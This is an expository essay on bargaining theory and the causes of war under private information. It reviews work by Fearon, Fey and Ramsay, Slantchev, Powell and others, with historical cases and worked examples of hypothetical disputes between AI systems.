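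The two sides of this debate also disagree about what happens after A refuses. B now knows that A is strong and would gladly offer 60, so Fey and Ramsay (2007) blame the war on rules that allow only one offer. Slantchev and Tarar reply that if A has more than two possible types, B can still hope after a refusal that A is not the strongest. Suppose war costs each side 10, and A's chance of winning could be 25, 50 or 75 per cent. If B gives these types probabilities of 47, 33 and 20 per cent, its best first offer is 15, which only the weakest type accepts. After a refusal, B would still rather offer 40 and risk war with the strongest type than offer 65 and avoid war. B will eventually make an offer that only the strongest type would refuse, but a dissatisfied opponent may attack before then.

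A more basic objection to the inference from the dice game is that threatening war is unlike proposing a bet. Fey and Ramsay's theorem is related to results in economics about why rational traders won't bet against each other merely because they have different information. A trader who proposes a bet risks having the other side accept it, so the proposal is good evidence of confidence. Slantchev and Tarar point out that an agent threatening war usually hopes that the other side will give in. A weak agent can hope for this as much as a strong one, so the threat is poor evidence of strength unless it carries a real risk of war.

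In Fey and Ramsay's model, a side gains nothing from such a bluff, because the terms don't depend on who stood firm. They show that if a side that stands firm instead takes everything from one that negotiates, and each side's losses from war are worth less than half the stakes, both stand firm and fight, even when the odds are equal and neither side has private information.

### When either side can attack alone

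In their 2011 paper, Fey and Ramsay drop the requirement that both sides consent to war. Each side has 50 units and can either keep the peace or attack. They call a side optimistic if it expects more from war than from peace, based only on what it knows about itself. In their first example, each side is equally likely to have a new weapon, a defence against it, or neither. The table gives a side's chance of winning, in per cent.

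| What the side has | Against the weapon | Against the defence | Against neither | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon | 50 | 30 | 90 | 57 |
| The defence | 70 | 50 | 50 | 57 |
| Neither | 10 | 50 | 50 | 37 |

If war reduces each side's payoff by 5, a side with either the weapon or the defence expects about 52 from war and is therefore optimistic. But in the only equilibrium, sides with the weapon attack and sides with the defence don't. A side's decision matters only if the other side isn't attacking, which means the other side doesn't have the weapon. Against such opponents, a side with the weapon wins 60 per cent of the time on average, so it expects a payoff of 55 from war. A side with the defence wins only half the time, so it expects 45.

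Mutual optimism is neither sufficient nor necessary for war. Two sides that both have the defence are optimistic but stay at peace, while a side with the weapon goes to war with a side that has neither the weapon nor the defence and is quite pessimistic.

War is possible even if nobody is optimistic. In another example, one type in three has a weakness. The other two types beat it 65 per cent of the time, and all other fights are even. Each side loses 10 by fighting, so no type expects more than 45 from war. In one equilibrium everyone keeps the peace, but in another every side without the weakness attacks. Each expects any opponent without the weakness to attack anyway, so its own choice matters only against a weak opponent, and attacking one is worth 55. War then breaks out in eight cases out of nine. Every type does worse on average than in the peaceful equilibrium, so agents who could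 coordinate beforehand would presumably choose peace. They couldn't do this in the weapon example, which has no peaceful equilibrium.

Fey and Ramsay prove two general results about disputes in which either side can attack and the peaceful terms don't depend on how the sides behave. If no type on either side is optimistic, a peaceful equilibrium exists, but if even one type on one side is optimistic, every equilibrium in which the sides don't randomise carries some risk of war. Whenever war occurs in such an equilibrium, it also occurs in some state where the two sides aren't both optimistic. They compare this to an office shared by two students, where the light is often on when both are in, but either could have switched it on alone.

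Sharing secrets in only one direction can start a war that ignorance on both sides had prevented. Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, observe that if two sides are mutually optimistic but at peace, fully informing one of them leads to war. In the weapon example, suppose both sides have the defence, B finds out what A has, and A knows that B has found out. B won't attack, because nothing it might have would give it better than even odds against the defence. A can no longer infer from B's restraint that B lacks the weapon, since B would now hold back even if it had it. A therefore falls back on its average chance of winning, which is 57 per cent, and attacks.

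### When both sides agree on the odds

Two sides that agree on the odds of winning can still fail to reach a deal that both prefer to war. Suppose A and B are dividing stakes worth 100 and both know that the odds are even, but B doesn't know how much A cares about the stakes. War would reduce A's payoff by 5 if it cares a lot and by 40 if it cares little, so A would accept no less than 45 in the first case and 10 in the second. War would reduce B's payoff by 20. If B offers 45, A accepts in either case and B keeps 55. If B offers 10, B gets 90 if A accepts and an expected 30 if A fights. B does better with the low offer if it thinks the chance that A cares a lot is below 7/12. If A does care a lot, it rejects that offer and they fight, even though they agree on the odds. Step 5 of the LessWrong argument, in which the agents agree on how the war would go, is therefore not enough for peace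 without step 4, in which they agree on everything else as well.

As the case of the secret weapon showed, even that isn't enough unless each side knows that the other agrees. *What the Enemy Knows*, a note in the *British Journal of Political Science*, argues that uncertainty about what the other side knows is sufficient for war. A variation on the earlier numbers shows how. A is ordinary, so the odds are even, but B starts out 80 per cent confident that A is strong and would therefore concede up to 94 units. There is one chance in four that B's spies have discovered the truth, and A can't tell whether they have. A could safely demand 70. If it demands 90, as a strong A also would, it gets 90 three times out of four and a war worth 30 otherwise, an average of 75, so it demands 90. If the spies have succeeded, B refuses and the two go to war, although both know that the odds are even and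 what the war will cost.

If B refused, A would learn that its bluff had failed and would want to make another offer if there were time. But if B could count on a better offer after every refusal, it would have a reason to refuse the first offer even if its spies had found nothing.

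## Why would a rational agent hide or exaggerate what it knows?

Two agents that agree on how a war between them would go can still hide how much they care about the stakes. In the earlier dispute over a data centre, each side would lose ten servers by fighting. Suppose the odds are even, but A doesn't know how much B wants the data centre. If B values it at 100 servers, B would lose 10 per cent of that value by fighting, compared with 40 per cent if B values it at only 25. B may have good reasons to hide its valuation from A.

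### Gambling on what the other side wants

In Fearon's model, A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights. Fearon has in mind a state that seizes some territory and leaves its rival to accept this or go to war to reverse it. Suppose the stakes are worth 100 units, each side is equally likely to win, and war would cost A 10. B's cost is equally likely to be 10 (a "keen" B) or 40 (a "lukewarm" B), and only B knows which.

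War is worth 40 to a keen B and 10 to a lukewarm one. A keen B will therefore accept any demand up to 60, and a lukewarm B any demand up to 90. If A knew which it was facing, it would demand exactly that much and there would be no war. Since it doesn't know, it faces the risk-return trade-off again, with two demands to consider:

- If A demands 60, B always accepts, and A gets 60.
- If A demands 90, a lukewarm B accepts but a keen B fights. A gets 90 half the time and its war payoff of 40 the other half, so its average is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65.

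A keen B would fight over a demand in between, such as 75, just as surely as over 90, and a lukewarm B would give up less. A therefore demands 90, and war follows half the time, even though A and either type of B would have been better off with an even split than with war.

If A's own cost of war were 30, it would play safe. Its war payoff would then be only 20, so demanding 90 would bring in an average of 55, less than the certain 60. More generally, let $r$ be the probability that B is lukewarm, and let $c_K$ and $c_L$ be the costs of war for a keen and a lukewarm B. A does better to gamble when

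$$r\,(c_L - c_K) > (1-r)\,(c_A + c_K).$$

The left-hand side is the extra share that A would get from a lukewarm B, multiplied by the chance of facing one. The right-hand side is what A would lose by fighting a keen B instead of settling, multiplied by the chance of facing one. In the example, the two sides are 15 and 10 if A's cost is 10, and 15 and 20 if it is 30. The odds of winning don't appear in the inequality as long as the larger demand doesn't exceed the whole stakes, so a stronger A would demand more but would have no more reason to gamble.

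With only two types, A can be completely safe and still get a good deal. This is harder when B's cost could be anything from 0 to 40, with every value equally likely. A can then be sure of peace only by demanding no more than 50, the expected result of the war. Let $z$ be the amount that A demands on top of this, $F(z)$ the probability that B's cost is below $z$, and $f(z)$ the density of that distribution, meaning the rate at which the risk of war rises as A asks for more. A's best demand satisfies

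$$f(z)\,(z + c_A) = 1 - F(z).$$

A's best demand is the point at which the extra risk from asking for slightly more exactly cancels the extra gain. If A's cost of war is 10, its best demand is 65, and war follows in three cases out of eight. If its cost is 30, its best demand is 55, and war follows in one case out of eight. A takes no risk only if its cost is at least 40. Fearon proves that, for a broad class of distributions, there is some risk of war if A's cost is low enough.

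### Why A can't just ask

A could ask B how much it wants the data centre. Suppose A reduced its demand to 60 whenever B claimed to be keen. A keen B would make this claim, but so would a lukewarm one, since it would then keep 40 units instead of 10. A would therefore learn nothing from the answer and go back to demanding 90.

Fearon proves that the same thing happens with any finite number of types and any finite set of statements by B, provided that making a statement doesn't itself lower B's payoff and A doesn't choose its demand at random. Suppose two statements led A to make different demands. Any B that would give in to the larger demand could do better by making the statement that leads to the smaller one, so only types that would fight would face the larger demand. But A would never make a demand that was certain to start a war, because it could instead ask for the war's expected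 result, which every type would accept. A must therefore make the same demand whatever B says, and the overall risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

A keen B ends up in a war even if it tells A the truth, because a lukewarm B would have said the same thing.

Fearon notes that talk alone can still matter in some other kinds of bargaining, for instance by showing that a buyer is serious about negotiating. Agents that expect to meet again in similar disputes may also be able to build a reputation that a lie would damage.

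### Strong agents may hide their strength

A lukewarm B that claims to be keen is exaggerating to get a larger share. An agent may also want to hide its strength, because an enemy that underestimates it will be easier to beat. Fearon mentions both motives, and they can conflict for a strong agent, which wants the other side to think it is strong while they negotiate but weak if they fight.

Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* models why a strong side might hide its strength. A makes a demand, and if B refuses, B can mobilise extra forces before the war begins. Suppose the prize is worth 100 units and mobilising costs B 20. Mobilising cuts a strong A's chance of winning from 80 to 50 per cent, but a weak A's only from 40 to 30 per cent, so it is worthwhile for B only if A is probably strong. A strong A that reveals its strength may get better terms, but if they fight anyway, B will mobilise and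 A's chance of winning will be 30 percentage points lower.

Slantchev finds equilibria in which a strong A sometimes makes a large demand and sometimes makes the same modest demand as a weak A. B refuses the modest demand less often, and doesn't mobilise when it does refuse. A strong A asks for less than it might have got so that the war will be easier if the talks fail.

Slantchev argues that China would have preferred to deter the UN advance into North Korea in 1950, but hid its army because displaying it would have exposed it to superior American air power. To judge whether China would intervene, the American government looked for the expensive preparations that a country intending to fight would make. It found few and concluded that the risk was negligible. In late November, American commanders put the number of Chinese "volunteers" in North Korea at no more than about 70,000. China had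 moved in over 300,000 troops, who hid during the day and had orders to stand motionless if an aircraft appeared. The UN offensive that began on 24 November ran into a mass counter-attack.

If this is right, an agent that doesn't show its strength gives only weak evidence that it lacks any. This also complicates step 2 of the LessWrong argument, in which an agent with a hidden advantage has a reason to reveal it. The agent also has a reason to hide the advantage, unless it can prove the advantage exists without undermining it.

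In Fearon's example of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan could not easily show Russia how strong it was. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese announcement about the quality of Japan's troops, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan.

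### Making a claim believable

An agent that can't persuade its rival with words can try a costly signal. To be convincing, the signal must be one that a weak or lukewarm agent would avoid even if it knew the bluff would work. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A state can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it fails to carry out its threat.

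In the demand model, a keen B would never give up anything to send a signal, because A takes the whole gain from avoiding war and a keen B gets 40 units whether or not A believes it is keen. Suppose instead that A and B split the gain equally once A is confident about B's type. If A's cost is 10, a keen B gets 50 units and a lukewarm B gets 35.

B can show that it is keen by destroying five of its own servers while A watches. A keen B values the data centre at 100 servers, so it loses 5 per cent of the stakes. It ends up with 45 per cent, which beats the 40 per cent it would get by fighting if A took it for lukewarm. A lukewarm B values the data centre at only 25 servers, so it would lose 20 per cent by destroying five. Even if A believed the bluff, B would end up with 30 per cent, less than the 35 per cent it gets by being honest. Only a keen B destroys the servers, so A can believe the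 signal and the two sides avoid war, though B loses five servers.

Signals between states are often more dangerous. Suppose B can only show it is keen by mobilising, which has a 40 per cent chance of setting off a war. A keen B accepts this risk, because it expects 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 = 46. A lukewarm B doesn't, because it would expect 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34. The signal therefore distinguishes the two types, but since B is keen half the time, it leads to war in 20 per cent of cases. If A would otherwise have demanded 65 from both types, which a keen B would fight over, the signal lowers the chance of war from 50 to 20 per cent. But if A would otherwise have settled for 50, which both types would accept, the signal raises the chance of war from zero to 20 per cent.

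If the mobilisation had less than a 37.5 per cent chance of causing a war, a lukewarm B would mobilise too, so mobilising would no longer distinguish a resolute B from a lukewarm one. This is why Fearon thinks a rational state may deliberately run a real risk of a war that nobody wants.

An agent can lose less by tying its hands, because it is penalized only if it backs down. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in the 1950s looked for ways to make US promises to fight for other countries credible. A leader might make a public pledge that would be humiliating to break. But if the opponent still doesn't give way, the leader may now prefer war to retreat. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two kinds of signal, one in which the sender's losses are spread over instalments and one in which the sender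 can later reduce them.

Some signals make war less likely. *Signaling strength with handicaps* (2022) presents a model in which a strong state shows its strength by deliberately making its own forces less effective. This is convincing if strong states are better than weak ones at fighting with the handicap, and it can reduce the risk of war without the strong state reducing its demands. Whether a signal makes war more likely therefore depends on the kind of sacrifice the sender makes, not just its size.

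An agent may even use war as a signal. If giving way in one dispute would suggest to other rivals that it has a lot to lose from fighting, the agent may prefer a war in which it loses more than the dispute is worth. Fearon reports that people sometimes explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam in this way. A small nation might also fight a war that it expects to lose, to show that conquering it will always be hard.

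### July 1914

Fearon's main example of these incentives is the July 1914 crisis that led to the First World War. German leaders secretly endorsed Austria's plans to crush Serbia that month. They could have avoided a terrible miscalculation by finding out what Russia and Britain would do. On 21 July, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, because Russia had a reason to give it whether or not it was true. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted in a cable that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

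Germany also hid its own position. Its chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, didn't want to reveal how strongly he supported Austria, because Germany would then look like the aggressor. That might have cost him the support of the Social Democrats at home and turned British public opinion against Germany. He therefore avoided asking the British directly what they would do in a war, and pretended to go along with their proposals for a mediation conference. Fearon suggests that this may have kept the British foreign secretary from seeing the need for a stronger warning until 29 July. By then, Austria and Germany would have found it harder to back down.

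The crisis also shows that signalling can be dangerous. Bethmann Hollweg feared that France and Britain would take German mobilisation for a bluff and reply with a bluff of their own. European leaders believed that striking first gave a large advantage, and Fearon thinks this is why a few costly signals were enough to commit both sides to war.

Private information was only one cause of the war. German leaders also feared that Russia would become much stronger, and Fearon accepts that this made them more willing to risk war. The case is good evidence that leaders disbelieve true statements for the reasons in the model, but it can't show that better information would have been enough to keep the peace.

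### Does private information explain real wars?

Fearon has doubts about whether hidden strength causes wars. If hidden strength often mattered, a leader who saw an opponent refuse to back down should conclude that the opponent was stronger than expected. He knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way in a crisis, although they often change their minds about how willing an opponent is to fight. He suggests that leaders may disagree about relative strength because war is too complicated to predict, rather than because they have different private information. This weakens the case that private information about weapons causes war, but it doesn't affect the case for private information about values.

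A different complaint is that the theory can't explain why one dispute ends in war and another doesn't, since states always have secrets and reasons to lie about them. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that explaining an individual war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the demand model, for example, war depends on whether B is keen, which A can't know. Fearon's reply to the more general complaint is that we need to know how private information causes war before we can ask what makes this more likely. This seems reasonable, since the model predicts that war becomes less likely if A's cost of war rises from 10 to 30, even though it can't predict whether a particular A and B will fight.

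In *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008) object, as Fey and Ramsay did, to models that allow only one offer. In their model, the sides take turns making offers, and either can attack at any time. If the dissatisfied side is patient enough, there are equilibria in which it answers a poor offer with a counter-offer, the other side accepts, and war never occurs. They point to the Agadir Crisis of 1911, when Germany demanded all of the French Congo but settled for considerably less, without fighting, after several rounds of offers.

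On this view, private information causes war only when combined with another problem, such as a leader who expects to lose office soon, slow messages, an opponent who uses the delay to mobilise, or a signal that has locked one side in. This is encouraging for AI systems that can exchange offers in milliseconds, since shorter delays make it easier to be patient. But the same model also has equilibria in which a poor offer leads straight to war, however patient the sides are. Leventoğlu and Tarar think the peaceful equilibria are more plausible where both kinds exist, but this is a judgement about how the agents would behave, which the model doesn't prove.

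Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, accepts that private information matters but thinks it gives a strange account of some wars. In the standard models, a side that knew the least its opponent would accept would always offer it. Britain and France made growing concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while they were unsure of his aims. But by the time Britain went to war, it was less uncertain and had become convinced that it faced an opponent it didn't want to satisfy. A few days before the war, the British foreign secretary wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East.

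A defender of the standard account could reply that Germany was still unsure whether Britain would fight. Powell allows that this fits the events of 1939, but he finds it much harder to reconcile with Germany's plans in the summer of 1940 for an all-out air offensive and an invasion. His own explanation is the commitment problem.

Powell's other objection is that wars can go on long after the two sides have learned about each other. He cites Fearon's later argument that after a few years of civil war, rebels and governments usually have an accurate idea of each other's capabilities, tactics and determination. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Wars between states are usually much shorter, averaging about 15 months between 1816 and 1985, so the objection is weaker for them.

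Explanations based on broken promises also have trouble explaining how long wars last. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) point out that if two sides fight because they can't commit to a deal, it is unclear how fighting would solve that problem. Private information can at least explain how wars end, since fighting can reveal information that talking couldn't.

This learning may be slow when the secret is how much an agent wants something. *Slow to Learn*, by Spaniel and Bils, models a war in which one side doesn't know how much the other wants to conquer it. If the sides can make only one offer, this uncertainty has the same effect as uncertainty about who would win. But if they bargain while fighting, delay harms an agent equally however much it wants to conquer, so its willingness to keep fighting doesn't fully reveal what it wants. The war therefore lasts longer, even if each side knows exactly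 how strong the other is.

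## Is there any bargaining procedure that removes the risk of war?

Sometimes the rules of bargaining cause a war. In the dispute over the data centre, A's best single demand led to war half the time, but an arbitrator could have prevented this by proposing an even split. A bargaining procedure is any set of rules for making claims and offers that ends in a settlement or in war. Two very capable AI systems might use one that no human has thought of. This was one of the worries in the LessWrong exchange, because solving a few small games would prove little if the AIs then played one that nobody had modelled.

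Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, have the same worry about states. An international crisis has no natural order of moves, unlike an election, in which candidates declare, campaign and then face the voters. It isn't clear who gets to make proposals, whether a state can attack as soon as the other side rejects its offer, or where a mediator would fit in. A model's conclusions often fail when its rules change slightly, so Fey and Ramsay look for results that hold under every possible set of rules.

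### One proof for every procedure

The main tool is the revelation principle, which comes from the economist Roger Myerson. In any equilibrium of any procedure, however complicated, each agent has a strategy that determines what it will do at every point, depending on its type. The agents could instead hand both strategies to a machine. Each agent would privately tell the machine its type, and the machine would play the original procedure on the agent's behalf, doing whatever that type would have done.

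If both agents tell the truth, the outcome is the same as in the original procedure, and neither can gain by lying. If an ordinary agent reports that it is strong, the machine plays the strategy a strong agent would have used in the original procedure. The ordinary agent could have used that strategy itself, but it would not have gained by doing so, because the original strategies were in equilibrium.

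A procedure in which agents truthfully report their types can therefore achieve whatever any other procedure can. Economists call such a procedure incentive compatible, which means that no type gains by pretending to be another. A procedure is always peaceful if no possible pair of types ends in war. If no incentive-compatible reporting procedure is always peaceful, then no procedure is, including those nobody has invented yet.

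Fey and Ramsay illustrate this with a small crisis. A can challenge B over a prize. If it does, B gives in or resists. If B resists, A backs down or fights. Each side is either eager, with a low cost of war, or reluctant, with a cost of war greater than the value of the prize. In one equilibrium, A always challenges, only an eager B resists, and only an eager A then fights. The equivalent reporting procedure is a table with four entries, one for each pair of types. Two eager agents fight, a reluctant A backs down against an eager B, and a reluctant B gives in to either type of A. If each side has two types, even a game with thousands of moves reduces to a table of this size.

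The machine is only a device for the proofs, so nobody would have to build it. The proofs assume that the agents have a common prior and that an ordinary agent can make any report a strong one can, which excludes verification. Fey and Ramsay also require agreements to be voluntary. Each side can always act so that the outcome is either war or a settlement it likes at least as much as war, and it uses whatever an offer reveals about its opponent when deciding whether to reject it.

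### When only the costs of war are hidden

If both sides know the odds and only the costs of war are private, an arbitrator can guarantee peace by giving each side a share equal to its chance of winning. Whatever its costs, neither side expects more than this from war, so neither has a reason to fight. The arbitrator doesn't need either side to report its costs. Private information about costs, including how much each side cares about the stakes, therefore never makes war unavoidable.

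However, a procedure that always avoids war can't give an agent a better settlement for caring more. Without war, an agent's payoff from a report is the settlement it leads to, which is worth the same to every type. Every type would therefore choose the report with the best average settlement, so an incentive-compatible procedure must give every type the same average. Fey and Ramsay prove that if the costs of war can be as low as zero, this average must equal the side's chance of winning. At even odds, an AI would get half of the data centre on average, whether the centre is vital to it or it hardly needs it.

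An agent that cares a lot can do better than this only if the procedure carries some risk of war. Fey and Ramsay show that under any procedure, types with lower costs of war do at least as well on average as types with higher costs, and face at least as high a risk of war. Suppose B faced a lower risk of war if it reported being keen than if it reported being lukewarm. A lukewarm B loses more by fighting, so it would have an even stronger reason than a keen B to report being keen, and the procedure wouldn't be incentive compatible.

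These results can settle questions about models too complicated to solve. Leventoğlu and Tarar conjectured that their game of alternating offers would still have a peaceful equilibrium if both sides' costs were hidden, probably with the stakes divided according to the odds of winning and perhaps after some delay. Fey and Ramsay can show, without solving the game, that if costs range down to zero, any equilibrium that is always peaceful must divide the stakes in exactly this way on average. The agreement must also come without delay, because delay would leave less to share.

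### When strength is hidden

Suppose instead that both sides know what war would cost but not how strong the other is. Two AIs dispute 100 units. Each is strong or ordinary with equal probability, and only it knows which. If they are equally strong, each is equally likely to win. A strong AI beats an ordinary one 80 per cent of the time, and fighting costs each side 10 units.

A strong AI doesn't know which type it faces, so it puts its chance of winning at 65 per cent and expects 65 − 10 = 55 units from war. An always peaceful procedure must give every type the same on average, for the same reason as before, so every type must get at least 55. The two AIs would then need 110 units between them, but there are only 100. So no procedure can guarantee peace, even though both AIs know that peace would save 20 units.

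Learning about each other during the talks doesn't help the AIs. A strong AI would accept as little as 40 if it found out its rival was also strong, but would want at least 70 if it found out its rival was ordinary. Before the talks, the two kinds of rival are equally likely, so a strong AI still needs 55 on average.

If fighting cost each side 15, a strong AI would expect only 50 from war, and an even split would be just enough. More generally, let $\bar{P}_A$ be the chance of winning that A's strongest type would expect before learning anything about B, and define $\bar{P}_B$ in the same way. An always peaceful procedure exists if and only if

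$$c_A + c_B \ge \bar{P}_A + \bar{P}_B - 1.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.65 + 0.65 − 1, or 30 per cent of the stakes. The inequality fails when the two sides' strongest types are too optimistic for any deal to satisfy both.

Once this threshold is reached, some procedure always avoids war, but others may still lead to it. Suppose the only private information is B's knowledge of A's true chance of winning, which is equally likely to be any value from 30 to 70 per cent. Some procedure can then guarantee peace if the joint cost of war is at least 20 units. But if A makes a single offer, it will choose one that carries some risk of war unless the joint cost is at least 40.

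A third party could make up the shortfall with a subsidy. If it added 10 units to the 100 in the main example, each AI could have 55 and neither would want to fight. The subsidy has to cover the difference between the threshold and the joint cost of war, so it must be larger when that cost is lower. Fey and Ramsay note that in some disputes the subsidy would have to be almost as large as the prize.

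*Mechanism design goes to war* (Fey and Ramsay, 2008) proves that fines don't lower the threshold. A procedure could discourage bluffing by destroying part of the settlement whenever an AI claimed to be strong, but each AI would still need 55, and the fines would leave them less than 100 to share.

### War as the price of honesty

When fighting costs each AI 10 units, the best available procedure still leads to war in one case out of four. The AIs report their types, and the outcome depends on the two reports:

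| Reports | Outcome | What each can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | Even split | 50 each |
| One strong, one ordinary | Unequal split | 70 for the strong one, 30 for the other |
| Both strong | War | 40 each, if both are telling the truth |

An ordinary AI that reports its strength honestly gets 50 or 30 with equal probability, an average of 40. If it claims to be strong, it gets 70 from an ordinary rival. Against a strong rival, it ends up in a war that it has a 20 per cent chance of winning, which is worth 10 after subtracting the losses from fighting. Its average is again 40, so it gains nothing by bluffing. A strong AI averages 55 by telling the truth, which is just enough to keep it from attacking at the outset.

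Two strong AIs have to fight, even though they could split the stakes evenly and have 50 each, because an even split would make it safe for an ordinary AI to claim to be strong. An ordinary AI that did so would get 70 from an ordinary rival and 50 from a strong one, or 60 on average, so every ordinary AI would make the claim and the claims would be uninformative. A strong AI that was offered an even split would then have learned nothing about its rival, would still expect 55 from war, and would attack.

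A proof shows that no other procedure can do better. Against any given opponent, an ordinary AI expects 30 units less from a war than a strong one does. An ordinary AI that pretends to be strong therefore gets whatever a strong AI gets, less 30 times the probability $s$ that a strong AI ends up in a war. A strong AI must get at least 55, so an honest ordinary AI must get at least $55 - 30s$, or it would pretend to be strong.

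If ordinary AIs never fight, the overall probability of war is $s/2$. War destroys 20 units in total, so the two AIs share $100 - 10s$ on average, and this must cover one strong and one ordinary payoff:

$$55 + (55 - 30s) \le 100 - 10s.$$

It follows that $s$ is at least 1/2 and that war occurs at least a quarter of the time. Letting ordinary AIs fight as well would raise the minimum. By the same reasoning, less destructive wars have to happen more often to deter bluffing. If fighting destroyed 12 units on each side, the minimum would be one case in six, but if it destroyed 5, the minimum would be five cases in eight.

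The two strong AIs fight even though each has truthfully reported its strength, both know that the odds are even, and both would be better off with an even split. They would reopen the talks at this point if they could. But an ordinary AI that expected this would bluff by claiming to be strong, and the procedure would fail. It therefore works only if the AIs can commit in advance to a fight that neither will want once both have reported their strength.

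This result complicates the LessWrong argument, which relies on commitment to make peaceful agreements last, because here the AIs need commitment to make the threat of war believable. The threat can be partly self-fulfilling, since if each AI expects the other to attack, neither can stop the war by holding back. But as long as they can talk to each other, they have a strong reason to change those expectations.

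### What a mediator can add

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, study a version of this problem with a third party. An arbitrator can enforce a ruling, while a mediator can only recommend a settlement that either side may reject. They find that the best mediator still prevents as many wars as the best arbitrator.

When fighting costs each AI 10 units, no procedure improves on the one in the table. If the cost is 12, a strong AI that knows its rival is ordinary can expect 68 from war, so if the AIs report directly to each other, the rival must give it at least that much. To deter bluffing, two strong AIs must then fight six times out of seven. War therefore occurs in 3/14 of all cases, or about 21 per cent.

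A mediator who meets each AI separately can reduce the risk of war to one in six by withholding information. When a strong AI faces an ordinary one, the mediator recommends a 68 to 32 split in the strong one's favor seven times out of nine and an even split the other two times. When both are strong, the mediator recommends an even split a third of the time and otherwise quits, which leads to war. A strong AI that is offered an even split can't tell whether its rival is strong or ordinary. Its average payoff from fighting would be exactly 50, so it has no reason to refuse.

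This works because a strong AI gets more than it needs in direct talks. The mediator reduces its average share against an ordinary rival from 68 to 64, so ordinary AIs have less reason to bluff and two strong AIs don't have to fight as often. An arbitrator could get the same result by always imposing a 64-36 split, but a strong AI would reject that split if a mediator recommended it, because the recommendation would reveal that the rival was ordinary.

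Mediation of this kind resembles the "shuttle diplomacy" that Henry Kissinger popularised in the Middle East in the 1970s. According to a count cited by Hörner and colleagues, mediators were involved in 30 per cent of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46 per cent of those after 1990. They suggest that the value of confidentiality may help explain this. However, they compare mediation only with direct talks in which the two sides communicate once or twice, so longer talks might do better.

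The mediator also has to be willing to quit. Two strong AIs would both welcome another proposal after the mediator quits, and a mediator who cared about peace would want to make one. But if the AIs knew that the mediator would always keep trying, ordinary ones would risk less by bluffing. Hörner and colleagues accept that without a credible commitment to quit, a mediator may achieve no more than direct talks. Mediation therefore still depends on a commitment to let war happen, made by the mediator instead of the AIs.

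### When both costs and strength are hidden

An AI might know what it expects from war but very little about its rival's costs or strength. Fey and Ramsay (2007) model this in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, an early draft of their article, by letting each side know only its own war payoff. Both sides know that war is wasteful, so their war payoffs must add up to less than the full stakes, and every pair of payoffs that meets this condition is equally likely. Fey and Ramsay prove that no bargaining procedure is always peaceful in this case. The final article omits the case, but they published the result separately in 2008, along with a proof that wasting part of the settlement doesn't help here either.

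The proof starts with the temptation to exaggerate. Let the stakes be worth 1, and let $U(w)$ be the average settlement for an agent whose war payoff is $w$. The agent considers every rival war payoff between 0 and $1-w$ equally likely. If it reports a higher war payoff $\hat{w}$, it gets what an agent of that type would have got, unless the rival's war payoff is above $1-\hat{w}$. In that event, the two reports add up to more than the stakes, and the worst that can happen is a war, which is worth $w$ to the agent. To make honesty worthwhile, the procedure must satisfy

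$$(1-w)\,U(w) \ge (1-\hat{w})\,U(\hat{w}) + (\hat{w}-w)\,w.$$

Adding up this condition over a long series of tiny exaggerations, from $w$ all the way to 1, gives

$$U(w) \ge \frac{1+w}{2}.$$

An agent that expects 40 out of 100 units from war must get at least 70 on average from a procedure that always avoids war. The average agent expects about 33 units from war, so it must get at least 67 from the procedure. Two agents would together need about 133 units on average, but only 100 are available, so no procedure can always avoid war in this example.

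The 2007 draft also includes a formula for the best that any procedure can do in this case. Neither published article contains it, and it seems to be wrong. According to the formula, the agents should settle if the smaller war payoff is less than about 40 per cent of what remains after subtracting the larger one from the stakes. But the draft's own constraints imply that among pairs that settle, the two war payoffs can't add up to more than 50 units on average, and under the formula they would add up to 52.5. The cause is a differentiation mistake near the end of the proof.

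With the mistake corrected, the agents settle if war would destroy at least a quarter of the stakes and otherwise fight. They can do this without a third party. If the stakes are 100 units, each agent submits a sealed claim equal to 25 units plus two-thirds of its war payoff. If the claims add up to 100 or less, each agent gets its claim plus half of whatever is left over. Otherwise, they go to war. Two agents with war payoffs of 30 would each claim 45 and end up with 50. Two agents with war payoffs of 40 would each claim almost 52, and they would fight even though war would destroy 20 units.

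Even under the best possible procedure, war then happens in 7 cases out of 16. These are the least destructive wars, so the agents still save 27/32, or about 84 per cent, of what they would have saved by never fighting. The draft's broader conclusion still holds after the correction, since the best procedure settles the disputes in which war would be most destructive and lets the less destructive wars happen.

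The impossibility result also depends on the chance that a war would destroy almost nothing. If every war would destroy at least a quarter of the stakes, and all the remaining pairs of war payoffs were equally likely, the procedure with sealed claims would always be peaceful. This leaves some hope of peace between AI systems whose wars would be very destructive, although the threshold of a quarter depends on the assumption of equal likelihood.

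A similar problem arises in trade. In 1983, Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of a good, and either might value it more, no voluntary procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer's valuation is higher, unless someone subsidises them. If each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range, even the best procedure misses every trade in which the gain would be less than a quarter of that range. A's war payoff corresponds to the seller's valuation, and the most B would give up rather than fight to the buyer's.

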